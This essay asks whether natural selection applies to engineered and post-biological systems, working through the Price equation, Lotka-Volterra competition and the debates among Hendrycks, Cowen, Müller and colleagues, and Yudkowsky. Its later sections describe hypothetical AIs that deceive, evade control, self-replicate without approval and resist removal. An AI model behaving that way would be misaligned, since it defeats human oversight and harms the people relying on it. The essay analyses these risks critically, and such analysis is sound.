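# Does evolutionary theory apply to engineered and post-biological systems?

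## What evolutionary theory needs in order to apply

Evolution by natural selection occurs when a population changes because some members leave more copies or offspring than others and pass on the traits that made the difference. Biologists developed the theory to explain plants and animals. Whether it also applies to engineered and post-biological systems is a separate question. Engineered systems are things that somebody at least partly designed, such as programs, machines, AI models and modified organisms. Post-biological systems are populations, or whole civilisations, whose main actors no longer come from biological reproduction. Some writers expect selection to shape these systems much as it shaped animals, while others expect deliberate design to replace selection. They also disagree about whether artificial systems would displace living ecosystems or whether machines, people and ecosystems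 would continue to need one another.

The question is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in his article *Darwin Among the Machines* that people would one day be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote him in *The Selfish Machine?* and object that many such forecasts treated evolution as progress towards perfection, with machines as the next step. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. It would carry a coded description of itself, follow the description to build a second machine, and then copy the description into the new machine. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, count this among the oldest schemes for mechanical self-reproduction, but they judged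 that no technology available when they wrote could reproduce complex functional parts.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Most discussions start from a list that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew up. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which in plain words are:

1. The members of a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness, where fitness means the number of viable copies or offspring a thing can expect to leave).
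3. Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

Lewontin's first principle mentions morphology and physiology, but his argument doesn't depend on these biological terms. He specifies no mechanism of inheritance, and he notes that cultural inheritance would work as well as Mendelian inheritance. He doesn't require resources to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. On his account, anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

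He already had an example with no organism in it. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had put a strand of RNA into a tube with chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mutant strands were copied faster than the original under particular conditions. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 for the original. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, can also clearly meet the theory's conditions.

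Later work has revised the list, and several of the revisions matter a good deal for machines. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable. If tall parents have more children and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. Lewontin's later versions of the list require only the trait, not fitness, to be heritable.

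Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random. Engineers mostly produce directed variation, meaning new variants made with foresight. Selection can still act on these variants, so directed variation alone does not put engineered products outside the theory, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. He also sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. The same three conditions therefore apply to controlled selection, in which people set the criteria and decide what to copy, and uncontrolled selection, in which the environment sorts the variants and nobody decides.

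Fitness has to be measured per unit of time when some of the things being compared copy themselves in seconds and others take years. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. But A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, so after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

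The last repair is a requirement about causes. Godfrey-Smith argues that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait are part of the reason why some members of a population out-reproduce others. A trait can also spread by luck, or because it occurs alongside another trait that helps its bearers reproduce. For example, a clumsy file format may spread because it ships with a popular program, without being selected for itself.

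### The Price equation, and where design comes in

All three conditions can hold without producing any change. Godfrey-Smith gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable (0.74 in the worked version, where 0 would mean that a parent's wealth does not predict its offspring's). But offspring tend to be a little poorer than their parents. This decline exactly cancels the reproductive advantage of the rich, so the population stays the same.

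An equation that George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published in 1970 makes the bookkeeping explicit. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Give each parent a trait value *z*. Let *w* be its relative fitness, which is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average, so that the average of *w* is 1. Let Δ*z* be the difference between the parent's trait value and the average value among its own offspring. Then the change in the population's average trait is

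Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The new average of *z* is E(w(z + Δz)), since each parent counts in proportion to the copies it leaves. Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). The first two terms equal the covariance of *w* and *z* because *w* averages 1.

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, which Gardner calls transmission, is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, with more weight given to parents that have more offspring.

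In a hypothetical population of 100 programs, half have a trait (scored 1) and half lack it (scored 0). Programs with the trait leave 1.1 copies each on average, and the rest leave 1.0. The next generation has 55 copies with the trait and 50 without, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 55/105, or 52.38%. Every copy matches its parent, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole gain of 2.38 percentage points.

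Now suppose that designers go through the new copies and revert one in ten of those with the trait. On average, that leaves 49.5 out of 105 with the trait, or 47.1%. The selection term is still +2.38 points, but the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.048 × (−0.1), or −5.24 points, so the trait's share falls by 2.86 points despite selection in its favour. Reverting one in 22 of the copies with the trait would have held the share at exactly 50%. If the designers reverted more than one in eleven in every generation, the trait would eventually vanish, even though its carriers always made more copies than their rivals.

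So redesign enters through the second term. Designers can also act through the first term by choosing which programs to copy, which is controlled selection and appears in the covariance like any other kind. In genetics the second term is usually close to zero, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA does. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains that this is why biologists can infer selection when they see a lineage become steadily better suited to its surroundings.

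The inference fails when copying itself tends to change things in one direction. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations in three ways. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, learners picked teachers at random but simplified the songs slightly because of faulty memory. In the third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs but simplified them by more than the preference could offset. Songs grew simpler in all three simulations, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection caused the change in the first, was absent from the second and opposed the change in the third. Watching a line of software or aircraft improve over the years likewise does not, by itself, show whether selection caused the improvement.

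Critics find the equation empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner quotes, compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing, but defends it as a definition of selection general enough to cover any population. That seems right, but because the equation holds for every population with parents and offspring, we learn nothing new about AI models by showing that it holds for them. To learn something, we have to measure its two terms.

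The total change can also be split in more than one way. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, shows that change which looks like transmission at one level can be selection at the level below. For example, if a company tries fifty variants of a component in simulation and ships the best one, the change counts as redesign between product generations but as selection among the fifty variants. Some of the disagreement over whether design replaces selection is therefore about which population to count.

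### More and less Darwinian populations

The conditions so far are either met or not, but real cases are rarely so clear-cut. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith proposed that populations can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree, and he placed them in an abstract space with several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich summarise the main ones. The first is copying fidelity. Copies have to resemble their originals closely, but with enough errors to supply novelty. The second is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, or roughly, how far small changes in design make only small changes in success. The third is how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than its location. The fourth is reproductive specialisation, as when an animal sets aside egg and sperm cells and the rest of its body leaves no descendants.

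Paradigm cases score well on most of these. Marginal cases meet the bare conditions, or some of them, and fall short elsewhere. Most computer viruses copy themselves prolifically but have no source of new variation. Empires grow at one another's expense, but it is hard to say when an empire has reproduced. (Boudry and Friederich go on to argue that the more foresight steers a process, the less Darwinian it becomes.)

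It is also hard to identify the parents of anything that people assemble. Nettle holds that fitness only makes sense where the links between ancestors and descendants run one way and can be counted, and he cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that something with too many parents has no parents at all. A bacterium has one parent, but a large program may draw on hundreds of libraries, a rival's published ideas and the memory of everyone on the team, and some of those sources will have changed in response to the program.

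The graded view replaces an argument over a definition with empirical questions, such as how faithful the copying is and how many sources contributed. Its drawback is that the dimensions have no common scale, so two people can agree about every feature of a population and still disagree about whether "Darwinian" is a useful word for it.

### Survival without offspring

Some engineered systems, such as power grids, persist or fail but don't reproduce. The same would be true of a single machine civilisation that repaired itself and had no rivals. Whether selection can act on such systems is still disputed. Biologists have debated the question in relation to Gaia, the hypothesis that life and its surroundings on Earth together form a self-regulating system.

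*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) restates the standard objection, made by Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould, that there is only one Gaia, so there is no population, and that Gaia has no daughter planets, so there is no reproduction. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle once agreed, but in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* he rejects both points. He argues that there is a relevant population of interacting individuals and that selection can work through their differential persistence as well as their differential reproduction. Bourrat reaches a similar position through the Price equation. He defines *w* as relative growth from any source and concludes that selection without reproduction can even build complex structures, provided that the survivors expand to replace what disappears.

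Godfrey-Smith denies that differences in survival alone are sufficient for evolution by natural selection. He considers a case in which a disease kills more of type B than of type A while nobody reproduces. The proportions change because of a difference between the individuals, so he counts this as a fragment of evolution by natural selection, and he thinks it pointless to insist on a sharp border. His 2009 book adds the stronger argument that if the members of a collection can't multiply, the collection can only shrink, which leaves selection very little from which to make anything new.

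Much of this depends on how broadly one defines selection, and Price defined it very broadly. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), a manuscript from about 1971 published after his death, gives a definition that covers both Darwin's sense of the word and the older sense of picking a subset from a set, as a shopper picks apples. Under this definition, pouring liquid from a row of flasks into a row of beakers is selection if more is taken from the stronger solutions, because the amounts taken are non-randomly related to the solutions' concentrations. Survival of the durable is clearly selection by that standard.

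Whether sorting can produce intricate adaptation is a harder question, and here Godfrey-Smith's argument has force. Sorting can explain why the things that survive are sturdy, but not where their design came from, unless reproduction among the parts, growth of the kind Bourrat requires, or an engineer supplies new variants. For Gaia, relying on reproduction among the parts raises a problem of scale. Boyle et al. (2025) stress that natural selection acts locally, on interacting organisms, while the climate's habitability concerns all life at once and over far longer spans. A single artificial civilisation would have an engineer, which biology never had, but its improvements would then owe more to redesign than to selection.

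### Niches, carrying capacity and competitive exclusion

Selection concerns what happens within a population, so asking whether one population can displace another requires a few ideas from ecology. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) applies ecology's standard vocabulary to artificial systems too. It defines an ecosystem as an environment and everything that lives in it, and counts interactions as ecological only if they depend on the properties of those involved. For example, simulated agents have an ecology if one kind eats the other on contact, but not if they all bounce off one another in the same way.

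A niche is the set of conditions and resources that a population needs in order to persist. Carrying capacity, written *K*, is the largest population an environment can support indefinitely. Competitive exclusion is the principle that two populations limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist forever, because any lasting advantage lets one of them take the whole supply.

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked independently in the 1920s, gave competition its usual mathematical form. For two populations of size N₁ and N₂:

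dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Here *r* is a population's growth rate when it has the place to itself, and α₁₂ measures how much one member of population 2 holds back population 1, compared with one more member of population 1. An α of zero means no competition, and an α of one means that the rival uses up just as much room as one's own kind. The two populations coexist stably when

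α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁

In words, each population must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. Equivalently, each can increase from small numbers when the other is at its carrying capacity.

Suppose K₁ is 1,000 and K₂ is 900. If both populations use exactly the same resource in the same way, both α's equal 1. The first inequality holds (1 is less than 1.11) and the second fails (1 is more than 0.9), so population 1 drives population 2 to extinction because its carrying capacity is modestly larger. If the overlap is halved, so that both α's are 0.5, the two populations settle at about 733 and 533.

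The condition does not include the growth rates. Machines that multiplied a thousand times faster than trees would not exclude trees for that reason if the two used different resources. Speed can matter when both inequalities fail, because then whichever population gets far enough ahead excludes the other. The model also treats each *K* as fixed. But one population can ruin another without competing for its food, for example by draining a wetland or warming a river. To represent this in the model, *K₂* would have to fall as *N₁* grows.

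### Literal use, borrowed mathematics and loose analogy

People apply evolutionary theory to artificial things for one of three purposes, and the same sentence can serve any of them.

The strictest reading applies the theory literally. It requires identifying a population, defining what counts as a copy, and showing that copies inherit the trait in question and that the trait affects how many copies there will be. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* describes this reading for human culture, where learning from other people replaces genetic inheritance and Lewontin's principles otherwise stay the same. Nettle would ask for more. He thinks it reasonable to reserve "Darwinian" for cases in which selection plays a prominent part in producing design, because earlier theories such as Lamarck's held that design came from transmission, and Darwin's distinctive claim was that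 selection could produce design even if transmission did not.

Using only the mathematics of evolutionary theory supports fewer conclusions than applying the whole theory. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the Price equation to compare the strength of selection on artefacts that many people edit, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* does something similar for language. Price thought the same pattern extended to Mussorgsky, who chose pictures from an exhibition and wrote more music about some than others. Such results can be sound as measurements, but they don't show that the rest of biology applies. A covariance is not evidence that words or web pages have a survival instinct.

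Some uses of evolutionary theory are only loose analogies, including Butler's horses and dogs and most business talk of a "software ecosystem". Such an analogy may suggest where to look, but it can't support a forecast, because nobody has checked that the parts correspond. Nettle also warns that audiences remember the comparison and forget the qualifications. "AI models are in a struggle for existence" is a figure of speech if nobody can say what the population is, but it might be a literal claim about which models firms copy and which they delete, and somebody can count those.

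## The case that selection will shape artificial systems

Perry Metzger (2004) made the general argument for this position in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, a message to the futurist mailing list SL4. He claimed that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics, and he compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. He was answering the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought selection needed much more, including frequent deaths, large differences in reproduction and many generations.

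Metzger had a reply to each condition. Many single-celled organisms evolve without having a fixed lifespan. Variation will appear with time, since even two identical minds begin to differ once they have different experiences. Russian experimenters changed wild animals dramatically within about a dozen generations of breeding. And differences in reproduction can be small, because they compound. For example, a variant that starts as one in a thousand and makes 1% more copies than its rivals in each generation will make up half the population after about 700 generations, which is less than two years for a program that copies itself daily.

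Metzger's reply about design is weaker. Yudkowsky had asked for a correlation between heritable traits and reproduction, and Metzger answered that the correlation would matter less once entities designed their descendants instead of waiting for mutations. But without that correlation, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, and all the change comes from redesign. Metzger seems to have meant that the designers will compete too, so scarcity will select among their designs much as it does among companies and investment strategies.

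Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, quoted Metzger again and complained that he had not said how much selection pressure there would be. Yudkowsky argued that complex adaptations need far more of it than Metzger's conditions guarantee. A commenter on the essay granted that this might be so, but replied that selection can have dramatic results without building anything complex. If a tiny self-copying robot lost the circuit that stops the copying through a mutation, its descendants would go on multiplying after a single step of selection. The commenter also cited the economist Robin Hanson's example of space colonists who burn through shared resources as they spread. They could start out very rare, gain little in complexity, and still come to dominate the frontier.

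If 999 out of 1,000 machine civilisations stay at home and one expands, its descendants will eventually hold most of the territory unless the others stop it. This version of the claim that selection will shape artificial systems is the hardest to dismiss. Selection may still shape them even if most actors have no wish to multiply.

### Leisure, consciousness and work

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a population of uploads (human minds running as software) and other artificial minds. He described two ways in which a long period of such competition could make the population lose what people value while remaining intelligent and productive.

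In one scenario, minds outsource each function to whoever performs it best. An upload might hand its arithmetic to a specialised module, then its planning. Minds that kept everything in-house would fall behind. Eventually the economy might consist of modules trading services without belonging to any larger mind. Bostrom thought that such an arrangement might not be conscious at all. But if efficient thinking requires consciousness, competition will preserve it.

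In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up play, humour, art and idle conversation. Bostrom suggested that people enjoy these partly because they once advertised good qualities to mates and allies. Software minds might be able to prove their qualities with less effort, for example by letting others inspect them. In that case, a mind that used its time for dancing would have fewer resources for making copies of itself.

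A made-up example shows how slowly selection could work. Two groups of minds start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its returns on fun and grows by 4.5%. After a century the first group is 1.6 times as rich as the second. After a thousand years it would be about 118 times as rich, and the second group would own less than 1% of the total, but it would still have everything it started with. It would lose more than its share only if its property stopped being safe once there were no unclaimed resources left to expand into, and the argument from selection alone doesn't establish whether that would happen.

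Bostrom offered these scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts, and he thought that a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, might be able to prevent them. Nobody has to want such an outcome for it to happen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His precedent is the rise of agriculture, which fits well because early farmers were as intelligent as we are and presumably made sensible decisions each season, yet none of them decided that humanity should take up farming.

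Hanson reached a related conclusion from labour economics, first in the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and later in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). Training a good lawyer takes decades, but if she existed as software, a firm could run a thousand copies of her. Firms would keep copying their best workers as long as each copy earned more than it cost to run. Competition would push wages down to roughly that cost. Minds that refused to work for so little, or that objected to being copied, would leave few copies. Hanson expected most of the resulting population to descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people and to spend most of its waking hours at work.

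Selection in this world would be very strong, and it would need no mutations because it would draw on differences that already exist among people. It would work entirely through deliberate choices, with employers deciding whom to copy. But an employer who chose a less productive worker out of kindness would pay more for the same output and lose business to competitors who didn't. Hanson was less gloomy than Bostrom about the result, since software minds need not suffer hunger or disease and miserable workers are rarely the most productive. Both were writing about uploads, though, and nobody has yet uploaded a person.

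### Hendrycks's two premises

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this kind of reasoning to the AI agents that firms and governments are likely to build. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition among firms and among armies weakens the measures people take to keep AI safe.
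2. Evolution by natural selection tends to give rise to selfish behaviour.

From these he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

To support the first premise, he argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because an army, a bank and a private user want different agents. They will have heredity, which he calls retention, because developers build each system out of earlier ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He holds that similarity between successive versions is enough, without biological reproduction. Fitness will differ because people adopt and imitate some systems more than others. His example is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology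 as Chrome.

All this is plausible, but the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's table of things that meet them includes legal systems, musical genres and car designs, and he notes that many evolving things pose no threat, either because they aren't agents or because they can't exist without people. He goes too far when he writes that evolution by natural selection is "assured given basic conditions", which would leave only its intensity in question. In Brandon's example of inherited wealth, the conditions hold but nothing changes. Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter list of conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith, under which the variation must persist "without developmental bias". Engineers who redesign every new version in a preferred direction introduce that kind of bias.

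So the first premise depends mostly on what Hendrycks says about competition. He describes a company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year. The company finds it can save money by just telling the AI to produce a new campaign. Later it gives the AI access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire, and rivals that insist on human oversight fall behind. In his military example, commanders believe they will certainly lose a war unless they give their AI systems more autonomy, and that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. They may well accept that risk, even if every government would prefer that nobody took it.

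He also points to the history of the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that a person could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which are far more capable and much harder to understand. This is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It doesn't show that they will accept a system that works against them, because they would then lose something they care about more than transparency.

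Hendrycks argues that developers have too little freedom in choosing which systems to build for their choices to make the selection artificial. If a developer picks whichever model keeps the company competitive, the market in effect determines the choice, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich call it domestication instead, and doubt that even a fiercely competitive market would favour selfish traits. Hendrycks's answer makes the first premise easier to accept. But if ordinary product development counts as natural selection, we learn very little about what AI systems will be like from knowing that natural selection is at work, and the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise.

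### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Unlike the everyday sense of the word, this definition doesn't depend on what the agent intends or feels. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense because she protects relatives who share her information. An AI that automates a job and leaves people out of work has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. So has a program so charming that its users would protest if anyone tried to delete it. An AI that treats other AIs well but not people also counts as selfish.

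*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits more narrowly, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A translation program that spreads because it translates well passes on a great deal of information and needn't harm anyone. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, more or less by definition, but we need a separate argument to show that what spreads will do so at our expense.

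Hendrycks offers several arguments, none of which requires an AI to want anything. The main one is that an agent with fewer constraints should do at least as well as one with more. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "never break the law" can do, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. Systems that only seem useful may also spread about as well as systems that are useful, at least when users can't tell them apart. And operators will switch off a system that is easy to remove sooner than one that has become part of a company's daily work.

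Hendrycks then considers whether the processes that make animals cooperate would protect us. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and he thinks highly capable AIs would eventually have little need of people. Kin selection follows the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule that selection favours helping a relative if *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is how closely related the two are, *c* is the helper's loss and *b* is the relative's gain. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Because *r* is practically zero between people and AIs but 1 between copies of the same model, kin selection would encourage AIs to help one another rather than us. Selection among groups has the same drawback, since it favours kindness within a group and hostility towards outsiders, and AIs might do better in groups without people.

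He also does not want to rely on intelligent machines discovering morality. That would protect us only if there were moral truths discoverable by reason, those truths were good for humans, and the machines acted on them.

Earlier accounts of AI risk usually began with a flaw in training that gave one very powerful system a dangerous goal. Hendrycks's account doesn't require such a flaw. He expects many systems, each limited by the others, and he points out that an AI obsessed with making paperclips (a standard example in the older literature) would do badly against rivals without the obsession. That makes his account more realistic in one respect, but it also opens the argument about constraints to the objection that having fewer of them is not always an advantage, because agents that live among others benefit from being trusted. A firm known never to cheat can make deals that a firm known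 to cheat when it can get away with it cannot.

### Cowen's objection

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments but no formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics both offer many he could have used. Cowen finds this hard to reconcile with the probability of doom above 80% that he attributes to Hendrycks.

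First, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Most of us don't look for ruthless employees, so it's unclear why we would look for ruthless software. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward somebody for results when the employer can't watch everything they do. Such a contract can in principle get the best possible work out of an AI that is indifferent to risk. An AI that dislikes risk will slack off somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. An AI that did nothing useful would lose its funding, and selection would then work in our favour.

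As a toy model, suppose an agent willing to break rules gets 5% more copies than an honest one unless its customers catch it, in which case nobody copies it again. If they catch it with probability *d* in each generation, its fitness relative to the honest agent is 1.05 × (1 − *d*), which is greater than 1 if *d* is below about 4.8%. With a 2% chance of detection, rule-breakers grow from 1% of the population to half in about 160 generations, but with a 10% chance they fall from half to 1% in about 80. The model includes both the argument about constraints and Cowen's point about customers. Which effect is stronger depends on the copying advantage and the chance of detection, and neither writer estimates these.

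Cowen's suggestions have gaps too. The first protects the customer, but a ruthless agent often harms somebody else, and a company may be happy with software that deceives its competitors or the tax office. Hendrycks also partly answers Cowen by remarking that AIs can spread by seeming useful. A contract based on results has a similar weakness, because an agent that can falsify the results doesn't have to produce them. And AIs that could support themselves would not need our funding, although Cowen limits both points to the early stage of the process.

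On balance, the objection weakens Hendrycks's conclusion from "likely" to "possible". He describes a mechanism that could produce harmful AIs and explains why some familiar safeguards might not stop it. But he does not show that the mechanism is stronger than the forces against it, which he would need to do to conclude that catastrophe is highly probable.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Szathmáry and Steels, published a more cautious version of the argument in *PNAS*. They focus on what they call evolvable AI, systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends, including evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, agents that set their own rewards or deploy themselves, and AI that writes code for other software and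 for robots.

Their main distinction is between a breeder scenario, in which humans keep control of selection, and an ecosystem scenario, in which humans gradually lose that control. They predict that cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation will reliably appear in the ecosystem scenario, because these have emerged even in very simple systems of self-copying programs.

Such systems would not have to wait for lucky mutations. Bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three researchers think a language model could do something similar by predicting which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code that provides them and adding it to its own.

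They also think the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a virus that has no intelligence yet has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. An efficient self-copying system could do damage just by using resources that people need. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on AI being highly capable, whereas much of Hendrycks's does, since he expects people to lose control largely because AIs will outperform them at almost everything.

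The breeder scenario isn't entirely safe either, in their view. Farmers have bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect human control over the animals' reproduction. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a system with more of it may be better at deceiving people and evading their control. The worry is reasonable, since breeders know that selecting for one trait can change others. But the link between capability and evasiveness in AI systems would have to be measured, because its strength can't be inferred from cattle.

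Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a major evolutionary transition, a term that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in their book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In many of the book's examples, things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce as a unit, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Other examples were new ways of storing and transmitting information, such as human language. Evolvable AI seems closer to language than to the first animals, since the main novelty would be that evolution had moved to a new material. In the press release, Szathmáry warns that AI might replace humans or at least dominate them. The label alone doesn't support that forecast, because genes survived inside cells, cells survived inside animals, and language did not replace its speakers.

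They make a weaker claim than Hendrycks, who thinks that AI systems straightforwardly meet the conditions for natural selection and that the industry is already subject to it. They say that AI may soon become evolvable, and their firmest predictions are about a scenario in which people have lost control of its reproduction. Open Forum reports that they expect controlling AI reproduction as breeders do to make catastrophe less likely, although some chance of escape would remain. Hendrycks sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, but they think the level of danger depends on that difference.

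It may be hard to tell which scenario a real system fits. For example, a company might decide which model to release while agents built on it copy tools and instructions from one another without anyone's approval. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction especially useful but argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model. Researchers also disagree about timing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, report that Boudry shares their fear of uncontrolled evolution but thinks they overstate how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a threat of serious or irreversible damage can justify action before the science is certain. This principle supports taking precautions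 now but doesn't show how near the danger is.

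## The case that design takes the place of selection

Writers who expect design to replace selection make two separate arguments. The first is that artificial things may reproduce too rarely, vary too little or inherit too unreliably for selection to build much. The second is that people, or later the machines themselves, will choose which systems to copy. Either can be true without the other. Dog breeders decide every mating and still apply a great deal of cumulative selection, and a swarm of tiny machines could multiply with nobody in charge and hardly evolve.

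### How much selection is enough

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky listed the conditions under which selection among things of any kind can produce complex adaptations. The things must replicate and vary substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and the two must stay correlated. They must pass on their characteristics faithfully over long lines of descent, newcomers must often make up a large part of the population, and all this must continue for many generations.

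A simple calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. To reach 99 to 1, it has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes

ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96 generations

That is 48 years at two generations a year, or four days at one generation an hour. Other advantages give these times:

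| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | At two generations a year | At one generation an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 462 years | 38 days |
| 3% | 311 | 155 years | 13 days |
| 10% | 96 | 48 years | 4 days |
| 100% | 13 | 7 years | 13 hours |

These times are for a single change, but a complex adaptation needs many changes that build on one another. If a hundred changes, each with a 10% advantage, spread one after another, they would take 4,800 years at the slow rate and 400 days at the fast one.

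Even these figures are optimistic, because they start with a variant that is already fairly common. A new variant starts as a single copy, and bad luck usually eliminates it. Yudkowsky uses the standard approximation that its chance of taking over is twice its advantage, so a mutation with a 3% advantage succeeds about 6% of the time. The figures also hold only if copies keep the trait.

Yudkowsky's first test case is the corporation. Corporations compete, occasionally spin off new companies and sometimes go bankrupt. But much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and a spin-off can't have a copy of the parent's chief executive. If companies don't much resemble their great-great-grandparents, any selection more than four generations ago has left no trace. DNA copies itself with only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage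 can persist for the 768 generations that Yudkowsky allows for its spread. (The table gives 311 because it doesn't start from a single copy.) He estimates that corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution even if they copied themselves perfectly.

He agrees that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but compares this to what happens among stars. We are less likely to see stars that explode soon after forming, but new stars don't inherit the durability of the ones that lasted, so nobody expects stars to contain intricate organs that help them burn longer.

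He also compares the two sources of design in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of possibilities. If half of all companies fail, survival supplies one bit about what works. Picking the best of a thousand variants supplies about ten. A feature that takes hundreds of bits to specify therefore can't have come from a few rounds of company failures, so people must have thought of most of it. On this argument, selection continues alongside design but explains only a small part of the result.

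A commenter replied that companies copy one another's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. The objection is reasonable because a management practice can spread in months, while a spin-off may take decades. But the population in question then consists of practices rather than companies, and the same conditions apply to them.

Nanodevices, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves, fail to evolve for nearly the opposite reason. They might copy themselves so exactly, especially if their instructions are encrypted, that there is almost no variation for selection to act on. Yudkowsky imagines a heritable assembly error that cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. By the arithmetic above, the faster type would need about 42,000 years of continuous copying to go from 1% to 99% of the population.

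The devices would run out of material long before that. One device with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need only 132 doublings to match the mass of the Earth, which would take a day and a half at 1,000 seconds per doubling. A variant with a 10% advantage could take over in that time if it appeared near the start, but there would not be time for a long series of improvements. Afterwards, almost no new copies would be made, because durable machines would rarely break down and free up material. For Yudkowsky, the most frightening thing about such machines was that they could consume the planet and nothing interesting would ever happen again.

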